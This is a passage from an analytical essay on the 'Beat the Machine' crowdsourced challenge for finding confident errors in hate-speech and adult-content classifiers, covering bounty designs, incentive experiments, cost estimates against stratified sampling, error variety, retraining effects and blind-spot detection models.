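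Suppose the bounty is $1,000 for each percentage point of overall error removed, and Spanish pages are 2% of all pages. A participant who cuts the error rate on Spanish pages from 30% to 5% removes 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 of overall error, or half a percentage point, and earns $500. Anyone who submits the same group afterwards can remove at most the remaining 5%, which is worth $100. Repeats therefore lose value without anyone having to decide whether an error was expected. The total cost is also limited, because each payment matches a reduction in the overall error rate, which cannot fall below zero. Bounties for a model that starts with a 5% error rate can total at most $5,000.

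This scheme would pay very little if applied to hate speech without adjustment. In the earlier example of 20,000 pages, missed hateful pages make up only 0.005% of all pages, so a fix that caught them all would earn $5. The framework allows the owner to assign different costs to different errors, which would solve this. If a false positive counts a thousandth as much as a false negative, the missed hateful pages account for half of the total cost in that example.

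A harder limit is that the organisers can only verify improvements on groups that appear in their data. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model may seem to do well on every group because nobody collected representative examples of some of them. Many unknown unknowns come from such gaps in the data. "Beat the Machine" asks less of searchers, who need only one page and a judge's agreement and don't have to know how to build a better model. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a review of such programmes, mentions that organisers could pay for valuable information even when no immediate fix is available.

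### Experiments on paying for novelty

No published experiment seems to compare these three payoff schemes directly. Attenberg and colleagues introduced their versions one after another and did not run them side by side. The closest evidence comes from other tasks in which organisers wanted varied contributions.

When new and old answers pay the same, people tend to choose the easier option. Lasecki, Homan and Bigham (2014), in *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses From the Crowd*, asked 111 Mechanical Turk workers to describe five vague images. For each image, a worker could propose a new description, vote for an existing one, or take 2 cents to abstain. A proposal or vote earned money only if its description won the most votes. When a winning proposal paid 20 cents and a winning vote 4 cents, 20 workers made 39 proposals. When both paid 8 cents, another 20 workers made only 13 proposals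 and cast 86 votes. Lasecki and colleagues attribute the drop in proposals to voting being easier. A searcher in a challenge who can earn 50 cents from either a new or a known blind spot faces a similar choice. The comparison is loose because the workers earned money for popular answers, and an unusual description could easily lose.

A raffle on a German nature website shows what a flat reward can do outside the laboratory. From December 2020 to January 2021, every wildlife sighting that a volunteer recorded there earned a ticket for prizes that included binoculars worth about 1,800 euros. *Explicit incentives increase citizen science recordings* (Diekert, Munzinger and colleagues, 2023) compared the site with one that had no raffle. Records rose by about 15% relative to the other site, and the variety of species fell. Possible duplicates, meaning records of the same species by the same person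 at the same place on the same day, more than doubled. They explain only a small part of the increase, so the raffle did bring in extra observations. The increase came from the most active 10% of volunteers, while the other 90% showed no significant change.

A bonus for novelty may not produce more of it. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, paid Mechanical Turk workers 5 cents to reword a sentence. Some workers could earn another 5 cents for a version that nobody else had written, others for a version that matched someone else's, and a third group got no bonus. In all three groups, 99% of the correct sentences were distinct, and by one measure their wording differed from the original by about the same amount. This is weak evidence against novelty bonuses, because workers rarely repeated each other even without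 one, so the bonus was little more than a pay rise.

The instructions had a larger effect than the bonus. Workers who saw examples that changed only individual words wrote more accurate but less varied sentences. When Jiang and colleagues asked workers to reword another worker's version instead of the original, the results were more varied but less accurate. Challenge organisers might therefore affect variety through the sample errors they show searchers. Showing past successes could lead searchers back to the same blind spots, unless the instructions make clear that errors there no longer earn a reward.

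Participants in Sarrazin's laboratory experiment had more room to improve. Groups of three wrote pairs of clues to help another person guess a word, and a computer measured how distant in meaning the clues were from that word. Groups competed for bonuses based on originality, how well the clues worked, or the number of clue pairs, while a control group got a fixed payment. Paying for originality did not raise it significantly. Paying for quantity increased the number of pairs by about a third. It also made them slightly more original on average, partly because people's later ideas tended to be more original than their first.

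Sarrazin suggests the originality bonus may have failed because people were unsure what counted as original, even though the instructions explained the measure. A three-level scheme might have the same problem if searchers cannot tell which errors the owner expects. The result for quantity is harder to apply to a challenge. People who had to keep producing different clues for one word eventually ran out of obvious ideas, but a searcher paid for each error can keep submitting pages from the same blind spot.

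Dividing the same prize money among more winners can also reduce novelty. In *The Creativity Contest*, an experiment on collecting ideas from employees, doing so produced more ideas per person, but less novel ones. This gives some support to paying a large sum for a first find rather than many small sums for repeats.

Rewards for exploring did work for birdwatchers in New York State. eBird collects sightings from volunteers, who tend to visit the same convenient places. In 2015, it began to offer extra points for reports from chosen sites in two counties. These sites had no earlier records, and the points counted towards a lottery for prizes such as binoculars. According to Xue, Davies and colleagues, in *Behavior Identification in Two-stage Games for Incentivizing Citizen Science Exploration*, the sites received 482 of the 2,522 reports that summer (19.1%). The less visited of the two counties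 received 202 reports, compared with 87 in the previous two summers combined. The study had no control group, but the chosen sites had received no reports before the rewards began.

The birdwatchers knew exactly which places earned extra points. The owner of a classifier cannot list its unknown blind spots, but could list areas that searchers have not yet tried, such as particular languages, targets of hatred or kinds of website, and pay more for errors found there. Xue and colleagues updated the points every week, using a model of how volunteers had responded to earlier rewards. A challenge could likewise lower the pay for areas that searchers had covered and raise it for areas they were still avoiding.

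## Paid search compared with stratified sampling

Attenberg and colleagues ran their challenge against two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared the submissions with a stratified sample, which takes equal numbers of pages from each band of the confidence score. For each set of pages, they report how often the classifier was wrong:

| Classifier | Errors among stratified checks | Errors among paid submissions | Ratio |
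|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% | 1.6 |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% | 3 |

Stratified sampling is harder to beat than plain random sampling, and an organiser can make it harder still by reading more of the low-scoring pages. If the scores are accurate, someone who read only pages scored near 0.5 would find more errors per hundred than the searchers did. Attenberg and colleagues acknowledge this but add that every error found that way would be a known unknown. The table therefore can't show which method is better without some measure of how bad the errors were.

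### How severe the errors were

A quarter of the errors found through paid search were offensive pages that the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence. In the stratified sample, most errors had scores close to the decision boundary, where the classifier switches labels. The paper plots the full distributions but gives no comparable percentage for the stratified sample.

The paper doesn't report whether the quarter applies equally to both classifiers. If it does, about 7 in every 100 hate speech submissions were hateful pages that the classifier labeled harmless with certainty (0.27 × 0.25 = 6.75%). The same calculation gives about 6 in 100 for adult content.

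The 25% is a strict count. It leaves out a hateful page that the classifier passed with a score of 0.95, which most people would call an unknown unknown. *Illuminating Blind Spots* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) counts any error with a score of 0.65 or more as high-confidence, and cites several earlier papers that do the same. The 25% also leaves out confident false positives. Attenberg and colleagues don't report how many errors came from each of the two search tasks. If half came from the search for false positives, half of the missed offensive pages had a confidence of 100%.

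The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence, so searchers had good reason to submit confident errors. Even so, such errors could have been too rare for untrained people to find.

### Why the talk claims a larger advantage

In the 2011 talk, Ipeirotis says the error rate among submissions is "10x to 100x higher than base error rate". In the paper's figures, it is at most three times the rate in a stratified sample. The two claims are compatible because they use different baselines. The base error rate is presumably the share of all pages that the classifier gets wrong in normal use, where most labels are confident and usually correct. A stratified sample contains far more pages that the classifier is unsure about, so its error rate is higher.

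The figures below are invented to show how large the difference can be:

| Confidence score | Share of all pages | Error rate in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 80% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 5% | 8% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 5% | 12% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 5% | 20% |

A stratified sample gives each band equal weight, so its error rate is the plain average of the last column, 9%, as in the hate speech test. Weighting each band by its share of pages gives the error rate in use, about 2.6%, which is the rate expected in a random sample. Paid search, at 27%, finds errors at three times the rate of the stratified sample and about ten times the rate of a random one.

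A ratio of 100 would require a base error rate of about 0.27%. Ipeirotis doesn't state the base rates, but the talk's claim implies that they lay between roughly 0.27% and 2.7%. Both are below the 5% in the example of 20,000 random pages, which Attenberg and colleagues made up to explain the problem.

### What an error costs

Attenberg and colleagues give no cost per error, but their payments and the labelling prices in Ipeirotis's talk allow a rough estimate. Ipeirotis reports that Mechanical Turk workers on a different job, rating websites by suitable audience, labelled 2,500 sites an hour for $12, or about half a cent a site. At that speed and price, labelling 20,000 random pages, which contain one false negative on average, would take eight hours and cost $96.

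In the hate speech test, the organisers paid a bonus of at most 50 cents for each error found. Since 27% of submissions succeeded, they also paid the base rate of a fifth of a cent on 3.7 submissions per success, bringing the total to about 51 cents. A judge also had to read those 3.7 pages, which adds 28 cents at an intern's rate of 7.5 cents a page, for a total of 79 cents.

Stratified sampling finds one false negative and about 1,000 false positives for $96, which is less than 10 cents per error. Paid search finds one error of either kind for 79 cents. Comparing $96 with 79 cents would therefore make paid search look better than it is. The next table separates the two kinds of error, using the hate speech figures and assuming the top bonus for every paid error. One column gives the cost when crowd workers do the labelling and judging, and the other when interns do.

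| | Crowd workers, 0.48 cents a page | Interns, 7.5 cents a page |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, per false negative | $96 | $1,500 |
| Stratified sample, per error of any kind | 5 cents | 83 cents |
| Paid search, per error of any kind | 53 cents | 79 cents |
| Paid search, per false negative at 100% confidence | $2.10 | $3.14 |

For errors of any kind, paid search costs about the same as stratified sampling if interns do the reading and ten times as much if crowd workers do. For adult content, stratified sampling is cheaper even with interns, at 47 cents an error compared with 81 cents for paid search.

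Paid search has the advantage in finding severe errors. Even if the owner discards all other finds, a hateful page passed with full confidence costs about $3 to find, while finding any false negative by random sampling costs at least $96. A confident one would cost more. Attenberg and colleagues write that finding one error among a capable model's high-confidence positive labels may take millions of samples. If its confident "harmless" labels are that reliable too, each million pages would add $4,800 at the crowd's price. Stratified sampling falls somewhere between, but its cost per severe error can't be calculated without knowing what share of its errors were severe. With interns, it would match paid search only if about a quarter of its errors were confident false negatives. The paper describes mostly near misses, which suggests that the share was much smaller.

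These prices are rough estimates, mainly because the labelling speed comes from another task. A reader can often recognise pornography at a glance but may need several paragraphs to recognise hate speech. The crowd's labels were also unreliable enough that pages needed labelling more than once, and one of the talk's examples uses ten workers. Ten labels a page would raise the $96 price to $960.

Even fairly careful labellers would create extra work. In the 20,000-page example, the classifier correctly passes 18,981 harmless pages. If a worker wrongly labels 1% of them as hateful, they report about 190 false discoveries along with the one real miss. Someone reliable then has to reread all the reported pages, which costs about $14 at the interns' rate.

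The estimate also depends heavily on how many hateful pages the classifier misses. If it misses 1% of them instead of 5%, a random sample needs 100,000 pages and $480 to find one missed page. If it misses half, 2,000 pages and less than $10 are enough, so the owner has little need for a challenge. The price of paid search, meanwhile, leaves out the cost of building the system and training the judges.

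Prices have also changed since 2011. Lippmann and colleagues asked both crowd workers and a language model, GPT-3.5, to look at a confident error, write down a likely cause, and then write new examples aimed at similar weaknesses. The human examples cost more than ten times as much as GPT-3.5's. Retraining reduced confident errors by an average of 19.54% with GPT-3.5's examples and 16.80% with the human ones. The new examples served as training data and did not each have to beat the classifier, so their cost is not the cost of finding errors. The price difference still suggests that an organiser would no longer assume that searching has to cost what a human charges. Sampling has become cheaper too. If machine labelling costs 5% as much as human review, as at Pinterest, the interns' $1,500 falls to $75.

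### Weaknesses in the comparison

The searchers saw the classifier's label before they decided whether to submit a page, so they could drop pages it had labelled correctly. Dropped pages don't count in the 27%, while every page in the stratified sample counts towards the 9%. Suppose searchers tried 400 pages, dropped 300 and submitted 100, of which 27 were errors. They would have found errors in under 7% of the pages they tried, which is lower than the 9% from stratified sampling. This doesn't change what the organisers paid, because they didn't pay for dropped pages, but it does mean that the 27% comes from pages the searchers had already screened.

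Given that advantage, it is surprising that only 27% of hate speech submissions were errors. If the true label is beyond dispute, as the paper assumes, a searcher who sees the classifier's label and honestly disagrees with it should nearly always be right. Some searchers may have pasted in junk for the base pay, or hoped the judge would make a mistake. Others may have wanted the small bonus for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence. Some may have had a different idea of what hate speech is, in which case the true label is not beyond dispute. Attenberg and colleagues don't break down the unsuccessful submissions, so we don't know how many each explanation accounts for.

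The two methods also used different people, with Mechanical Turk workers choosing the pages in the challenge and students inspecting the stratified sample. The judges were student interns, so at least the final labels came from similar people. The paper doesn't mention whether the judges knew which pages searchers had submitted as errors. A judge who knew might have been more inclined to find something wrong.

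The missing sample sizes matter more for adult content than for hate speech. With 100 pages in each set, the 18-point gap for hate speech would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 28 points, which is clearly above zero. The 9-point gap for adult content would have an interval of about −2 to 20 points, so chance could explain it. Each set would need about 150 pages for that interval to exclude zero.

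Even that calculation assumes that each page is an independent draw, which is doubtful when searchers keep returning to the same blind spot. If two people found most of the 27 errors in every hundred by exploiting one blind spot each, the result depends on two discoveries, and another group of searchers might have done much better or much worse. It would help to know how many searchers there were and how many separate blind spots they found, but the 2011 paper gives neither number.

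The experiment also doesn't show which part of the design worked. People weren't randomly assigned to different payoff schemes, and no group earned a flat fee for searching, so the effect of the rising bonus is unknown. People might have found just as many confident errors for a fixed bonus or hourly pay. The paper calls beating the machine "seemingly" easy for untrained people, but doesn't report how long each find took them.

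The abstract of the 2015 journal version repeats the main findings that people found more errors than traditional methods did, and many more that the classifier had made confidently. It gives no sample sizes, costs or comparison of payoff schemes. According to the abstract, several unnamed companies had deployed the method "at an industrial scale". That is evidence that firms found the idea worth using, but it can't replace a measured result. Ipeirotis was similarly general when the NYU Center for Data Science asked what the project had found, answering that humans should always be part of machine learning solutions because they can guide systems towards what they haven't yet learned.

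### Why the success rate is not an error rate

A 27% success rate among submissions does not show how often the classifier is wrong across the web, because searchers choose pages they expect it to get wrong, and nobody knows how likely they were to choose any particular page. Checkers can estimate the overall error rate from a stratified sample because they know what share of all pages each band holds. They weight their results by those shares, which is how the 9% in the invented example became 2.6%.

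The success rate can also change while the classifier stays the same. Suppose 40 of every 100 submissions are junk that people send in for the base pay. If the organisers abolish the base pay and the junk stops, the same 27 errors come from 60 submissions, and the rate rises from 27% to 45%. The rate might also stay the same after engineers repair a large blind spot and the classifier mislabels far fewer pages, because searchers can move on to a smaller blind spot and succeed just as often.

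The usual test figures have a different flaw. Ipeirotis told the NYU Center for Data Science that most performance measures rest on a "closed world" assumption, which treats the data at hand as if it represented the whole world. A challenge can prove that a kind of error exists by bringing in pages from outside that data. To learn how often the error occurs, the owner has to measure how common that kind of page is on the web. In 2011 the team had planned that measurement but not yet made it, so the confident misses in the experiment could have represented a few dozen pages or many thousands.

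## Whether the errors were varied and usable

An engineer can describe a pattern of errors, watch for it and perhaps fix it, so a pattern is more useful than a collection of odd pages. Attenberg and colleagues therefore tested whether the searchers' errors had anything in common.

### Training new models on the errors

The test went as follows:

1. Take the errors from paid search, which include both false negatives and false positives.
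2. Train a new model to tell the two kinds apart, which means giving the right label to pages that the original classifier got wrong. Measure its quality by cross-validation, on pages hidden from it during training.
3. Do the same with the pages from stratified sampling.
4. Test each new model on the errors from the other source.

Both models did fairly well on pages from their own source, and the one trained on searchers' errors did better. Neither did well on errors from the other source. The text gives no scores, and it is unclear whether the sampled set contained only errors or every page the students inspected.

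Attenberg and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of page each method finds. The near misses that make up most of the sampled errors are hard for any model to learn from. They conclude that the searchers' errors come from whole areas that the classifier gets wrong and that sampling leaves unexplored, rather than being "disparate outliers".

### Patterns without variety

The result is evidence against the errors being isolated oddities. If they had nothing in common, training on some of the pages would not help the new model classify the hidden ones, and it would do little better than guess.

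But a hundred near-copies would pass the test even more easily. Suppose 50 of the errors were Spanish pornography that the classifier wrongly approved and the other 50 were articles on breast cancer that it wrongly flagged. A model could separate the two groups using a handful of words, and the owner would have learned of only two kinds of error.

This has happened with another collection of hard examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, studied models that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. One set of examples was meant to test reasoning about numbers. A model that had failed on this set caught up completely after training on 100 of the examples, far too few to teach arithmetic. The set was narrow. In 35% of the examples, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and for 95%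 of those the right answer was "leaves it open". Three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the set.

Cross-validation is especially likely to overstate a model's performance when searchers submit several pages from one website. Suppose someone submits three pages from the same forum and the test splits the errors at random into five parts. When one of the three pages is in the held-out part, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the others is in the training data. The model may then learn to detect the forum instead of the abuse. Keeping all the pages from one site or one searcher in the same part would prevent this, but Attenberg and colleagues don't mention doing so.

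A model can also do well on this test without learning anything about blind spots. Every page in a set of errors has the opposite label to the one the classifier gave it, so a model can succeed by learning the reverse of the classifier's rules, such as that pages full of slurs are harmless and pages without any are hateful. This works best on confident errors, because a history of racism that quotes dozens of slurs looks very different from a hateful page that contains none, while harmless and hateful pages that the classifier only narrowly got wrong look much alike. The searchers' errors might therefore be easier to learn even if they came from a hundred unrelated blind spots.

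The cross-tests count somewhat against this explanation. Reversed rules work on any set of errors, so a model that had learned them from the sampled pages should have done well on the searchers' pages too. It didn't, although it may have been too weak to learn the rules. A better test would train a model to distinguish hateful pages that the classifier passed from harmless pages that it passed with equal confidence. The classifier gave both groups the same label, so reversing its rules would not help the model separate them.

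Differences in subject and style may also explain the poor results across sources. Searchers go to sites they know, while a sample contains whatever is on the web, so the two sets of pages probably differed in more than the weakness they exposed.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed most of that difference in a randomised study. Crowd workers wrote questions about the same pool of Wikipedia passages. Some earned 15 cents extra for each question that a model answered wrongly, while others wrote questions with no model to fool. RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, then learned from one set or the other:

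| RoBERTa trained on | Right answers on new questions that fooled a model | Right answers on new ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled a model | 49% | 68% |
| Ordinary questions | 43% | 74% |

Each version did best on its own kind of question, but much of what it learned carried over. The comparison with web pages is loose, since the ordinary questions were not selected as errors, but it gives a reason to suspect that some of the wide gap in the 2011 test came from where the pages were found.

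The clearest reason to doubt that the searchers' errors were varied is that Ipeirotis saw searchers probe the same holes repeatedly. Pages from a hole like pornography in other languages would be easy to learn and unlike the sampled errors, so they would produce the published result. The talk doesn't give the share of errors that came from repeat probing.

An automated search can get stuck in the same way. Bansal and Weld examined a search for confident errors on pictures of cats and dogs that gave every error the same reward. Most of the first five errors it found were photos of striped tabby cats near a cage. The reward gave no incentive to search elsewhere, since another error was most likely to turn up among photos similar to the last one.

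### Measuring variety

Measuring variety requires sorting the errors into blind spots. The classifier's owner could then learn most of what they need from three figures: the number of distinct blind spots, the share of errors in the largest one, and the number of new blind spots found per dollar.

In each of two hypothetical challenges, searchers submit 370 pages, of which 100 are errors. Both have the same 27% success rate as the hate speech test, and each costs $79 at the earlier estimate of 79 cents an error. In challenge A, the errors fall into four blind spots, with 85, 9, 5 and 1 pages. In challenge B, they fall into 26 blind spots, of which the largest has 12 pages and ten have one page each.

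| | Challenge A | Challenge B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 27% | 27% |
| Distinct blind spots | 4 | 26 |
| Share in the largest | 85% | 12% |
| New blind spots per dollar | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Cost per blind spot | $19.75 | $3.04 |

A and B have the same success rate and cost per error, but B's owner learned about six times as many things. A model trained on A's errors might well do better in cross-validation than one trained on B's, because it would have 85 examples of one pattern to learn from.

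Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a sample of insects, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing. It treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and measures a testing tool's efficiency by the number of species it discovers per test input. The methods also estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the usual estimate, the Good-Turing rule, which divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

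For challenge A, the rule gives 1 in 100, so the owner should expect to pay for about 100 more errors, or $79, before learning of another blind spot. For challenge B, it gives 10 in 100, so the next blind spot should cost about $8. An owner could use this figure to decide when to stop a challenge or change its payoffs.

The rule assumes that later finds arrive in the same way as earlier ones, but searchers break this assumption by going back to what worked. Many automatic testing tools do the same, but Böhme found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate for one of them over 8.2 months of testing on six programs. Mistakes by judges are a bigger worry here. A gardening page that a judge wrongly calls hateful resembles no other find, so it counts as a separate blind spot. If five of B's ten single pages were such mistakes, the true chance of a new blind spot would be closer to 5%.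 A second judge could check just the single pages with little work.

*A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) takes a related approach to faulty database records. It estimates the number of undetected errors from how quickly new finds decline as more workers search.

All these figures depend on how blind spots are counted. An engineer who plans to add a translation step would count pornography in ten languages as one blind spot, while an engineer who has to collect training pages for each language would count ten. Organisers who compare two challenges need to set the counting rule beforehand and have the same people apply it to both.

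Bansal and Weld avoid the boundary problem by measuring coverage. For every input in a test set, they find the most similar known error and multiply that similarity by the classifier's confidence in the input. The total is the value of the collection of errors. Suppose a test set has six pages of one kind and four of another, all with a confidence of 1, and a known error has a similarity of 0.8 to pages of its own kind and 0 to the others. The first error among the six pages is worth 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. A near-copy that raises the similarity to 0.85 adds only 0.3, while a first error among the other four adds 3.2. An error therefore adds more value if it is novel and if its blind spot contains many inputs.

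However, a set of errors can have high coverage without being severe. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* points out that the measure uses the classifier's confidence in the surrounding inputs, not in the error itself. On every data set tested there, a search that picked the least certain inputs achieved higher coverage than the search Bansal and Weld designed for the purpose. Coverage can therefore supplement the confidence figures for the errors but not replace them.

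### Why retraining made the classifier worse

The obvious use for the collected errors is as training data. Ipeirotis reports that the team could not add them "without degrading performance", but does not say how many they added or how far performance fell.

Attenberg and colleagues warn that oversampling a model's big mistakes, so that they make up a larger share of the training data than they do in reality, "can be catastrophic for learning". They compare this to the effect of outliers in linear regression, which fits a straight line to points by minimizing the sum of squared distances from it. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) lie on a line with a slope of 1. Adding one outlier at (4, 0) reduces the slope of the fitted line to 0.5. With ten copies of the outlier, the slope is −0.14, so the line falls even though five of the six distinct points lie on a rising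 line.

Something similar can happen to a classifier of web pages. Suppose that a million pages include 20,000 in Spanish, of which 20 are pornographic. The original training data contain five Spanish pages, all harmless. Searchers then contribute 95 pages of Spanish pornography. Now 95% of the Spanish pages in the training data are pornographic, so the classifier may learn that Spanish words are a sign of pornography. In the worst case, it flags all 20,000 Spanish pages, 19,980 of them wrongly, which lowers its overall accuracy by about two percentage points.

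The challenge creates this imbalance because a harmless Spanish page that the classifier labels correctly earns no bonus, so searchers have no reason to submit one. Before retraining, the engineers would need to collect ordinary pages from the same area or give the searchers' pages less weight.

Giving errors extra weight isn't always harmful. Attenberg and colleagues mention boosting, a successful technique that trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the examples the previous ones got wrong. But boosting keeps the earlier models and combines their votes with the new one's. Its hard examples also come from the same data as the easy ones, while searchers' errors come from elsewhere.

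Later experiments suggest that the damage depends on the errors. Liu and colleagues found that two sets of hard examples did no harm. Training one model on 100 of these examples closed over 90% of the gap, and the model kept its performance on the original test. Training on the narrow set about numbers also improved results on that set, but substantially worsened them on the original test. They suggest that such losses arise when the new examples contradict the old ones, for instance because the labels occur in different proportions, as in the Spanish example. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same trade-off for models that reason about tables, where training on altered examples improved results on those examples and worsened them on the originals.

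Questions that fooled a model were more useful for training when mixed with ordinary ones. When Kaushik and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on fooling questions, it answered 41% of the original test questions correctly, against 51% after training on the same number of ordinary questions. When they added the fooling questions to twice as many original examples, it scored 73%, within a point of its score with the original examples alone. But on 12 collections of questions from other sources, models trained on fooling questions typically did worse than models trained on ordinary ones, even with the original examples mixed in. This may change over many rounds. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), such data gave worse results than ordinary data at first and better results later.

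### A separate model of the blind spots

If the errors have a pattern but training on them makes the classifier worse, the owner can leave the classifier alone and train another model to recognise the blind spots. Ipeirotis implied this solution in his talk, without describing it, when he said the team could learn where the classifier was likely to be wrong and so turn unknown unknowns into known unknowns. Whatever the confidence score of a page that resembles past errors, the owner could then take the same precautions with it as with a low-scoring page. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey, calls such a stand-alone model a "separated rejector".

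Recognising a doubtful page takes less knowledge than labelling it correctly. For example, a model that cannot read Portuguese may still detect that a page is in Portuguese and that the classifier has failed on such pages before.

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives a case where a separate model is better than retraining. A driving program learns in a simulator that has no ambulances, and it can't tell a road with an ambulance from one without. Retraining can't teach it to treat the two situations differently, because they look the same to it. But ambulances may be correlated with something it can detect, such as a vehicle's size, and a second model can use that to decide when to ask a person for help.

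Because blind spots are rare, a model trained on the raw data would label everything safe. They therefore repeat the blind-spot examples until both classes are the same size, but this makes the model flag too many cases as blind spots. To correct this, they use the 30% of the data they had set aside to choose a threshold at which the share of cases flagged matches the true share of blind spots.

They tried the method on a computer game in which a bird flies between pipes, some of them dangerous in a way the playing program cannot detect. A simulated supervisor stepped in only when the program made a serious mistake, and the blind-spot model learned from those corrections. The program then requested help 14% of the time and scored −125 on average, compared with −316 when it never requested help and 13 when it always did.

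When the model learned instead from an expert's demonstrations, followed by a review of which differences mattered, the program asked only 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking. The expert flew low near the dangerous pipes, so the demonstrations contained little about the high positions the program would fly into. Similarly, a blind-spot model built from searchers' finds can raise an alarm only in places like those the searchers have visited.

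Such a model also has to pick out errors among correctly labelled pages, which the models in the 2011 test never had to do. In the earlier example, a million pages include 50 hateful ones that the classifier passes. Suppose 25 of them lie in known blind spots, and the second model recognises 20 of those but also flags 1% of all other pages. Reviewers would read about 10,020 pages to find 20 hateful ones, and the other 30 would still carry advertisements. That is 501 pages for each hateful page found, which would cost about $38 at the interns' rate, compared with $1,500 when checking pages at random.

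### How common each blind spot is

Whether such a model is worth running depends on how many pages each blind spot contains. The team planned to find out by searching for similar pages with "query by document". Yang, Bansal and colleagues, including Ipeirotis, developed this technique in *Query by document* (2009) to find blog posts related to a news story. It picks out the most telling phrases in a document, adds related information from Wikipedia in one version, and sends the phrases to an ordinary search engine.

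For a hateful page that the classifier missed, the search might return 200 similar pages, of which the classifier confidently passes 150. Reading those 150 would cost $11.25 at the interns' rate. If judges find that 60 of them are hateful, the blind spot contains at least 60 pages besides the original. It may contain more, because a search engine returns only its best matches. The search also depends on shared phrases, so it would miss pages that express the same hatred in other words, in another language or in pictures.

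A blind-spot model could help estimate how common these errors are across the web. The team would run it on a million random pages, which needs no human reading, and have judges read a random tenth of the roughly 10,020 pages it marks. If two of those pages are hateful, the estimate is about 20 in a million, though so few finds leave a wide margin of error. Engineers could use a figure like this when they try retraining again. In the Spanish example, they would use it to weight the 95 pornographic pages so that they count as one Spanish page in a thousand instead of 95 in a hundred.

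## Experiments on classifiers with deliberately created blind spots

In the live challenge of 2011, nobody knew how many blind spots the classifiers had, so nobody could tell what share the searchers had found. Later researchers avoided this problem by creating blind spots themselves. They left chosen examples out of the training data, trained a classifier on the rest, and compared ways of finding the resulting errors.

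### Removing part of the training data

Suppose researchers train the dog-and-cat classifier without any white dogs, then test it on images that include 100 of them. If it confidently labels 90 of these as cats, there are 90 errors to find. A method that finds 60 of them by asking workers 200 questions is better than one that finds 45 with the same number of questions, and anyone can test a third method on the same errors.

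Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, grouped similar training texts and removed a group to make sure there were enough confident errors to find. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, created blind spots because they wanted to check explanations of errors and needed errors whose cause they knew. When a test set has true labels, researchers can count a classifier's confident errors, but they can't be sure what caused them.

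Their classifiers sorted photographs of indoor scenes into nine kinds. To create false positives, they removed images containing beds from every class except bedrooms, so that the classifier would take any bed as a sign of a bedroom. To create false negatives, they removed images containing ovens from the kitchen class. They planted nine blind spots this way, with uneven results. On one test collection, a classifier made 618 confident errors linked to beds and only 9 linked to chairs.

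In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) created blind spots by training a classifier on only three of six kinds of object. In their example, a classifier trained on images of zebras, birds and trains labels an airplane as a bird with a confidence score of 0.999. The test images covered all six kinds equally, so the classifier had no correct label for about half of them, a far larger share than hateful pages make up on the web.

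Removing data also leaves less to learn from, which causes errors of its own. Lippmann and colleagues measured this effect with a classifier of film reviews. They removed reviews containing chosen positive or negative words, and trained another version on a random selection of about the same size. They then counted confident errors on test reviews that a program had altered to mislead the classifier:

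| Training data | Reviews left | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 25,000 | 1,725 |
| Random selection | 2,500 | 3,785 |
| First word list removed | 2,439 | 4,607 |
| Second word list removed | 3,138 | 4,394 |
| Half of each list removed | 2,438 | 9,231 |

When the researchers used a single word list, the shortage of data could by itself explain about three quarters of the extra errors. Only the mixed list had a much larger effect than random removal. Without random removal as a comparison, an experiment could easily credit a method with finding a planted blind spot when the method had found the ordinary mistakes of a poorly trained classifier.

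### Contradicting a rule

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed the main automatic search for confident errors. It divides a fixed collection of inputs into groups of similar ones. A person then provides the true label for one input at a time, and the search returns to the groups that produce errors. It can find only errors in that collection, while a searcher in "Beat the Machine" can submit any input but has little guidance on where to look.

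Vandenhof and Law combined the two approaches:

1. Choose the class for which a wrong label would cost the most, such as positive film reviews.
2. Collect the inputs that the classifier puts in this class with high confidence.
3. Learn short rules that separate these inputs from the rest. One rule might be that a review gets a confident positive label if it contains "best" and does not contain "bad".
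4. Show a worker an input that fits one of the rules. If its true label differs from the classifier's, the worker has found a confident error and reports it.
5. If the classifier is right, the worker edits the input until its true label changes, while making sure that the rule still holds. A worker who can't do this rejects the input.

The classifier in their experiments was a simple one that looks at which words a text contains and ignores their order. It adds up a weight for each word and turns the sum *s* into a probability that the review is positive, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Suppose the weights are 2.2 for "best", 0.6 for "tense", 0.2 for "thriller", −0.3 for "credits", −2.6 for "dull" and zero for everything else. A worker who receives the first review below might try the two edits that follow it:

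| Review | True label | Sum | Classifier's label | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best thriller of the year, tense to the end. | positive | 3.0 | positive | 0.95 |
| The best thing about this thriller is the closing credits. | negative | 2.1 | positive | 0.89 |
| The best thing about this dull thriller is the closing credits. | negative | −0.5 | negative | 0.62 |

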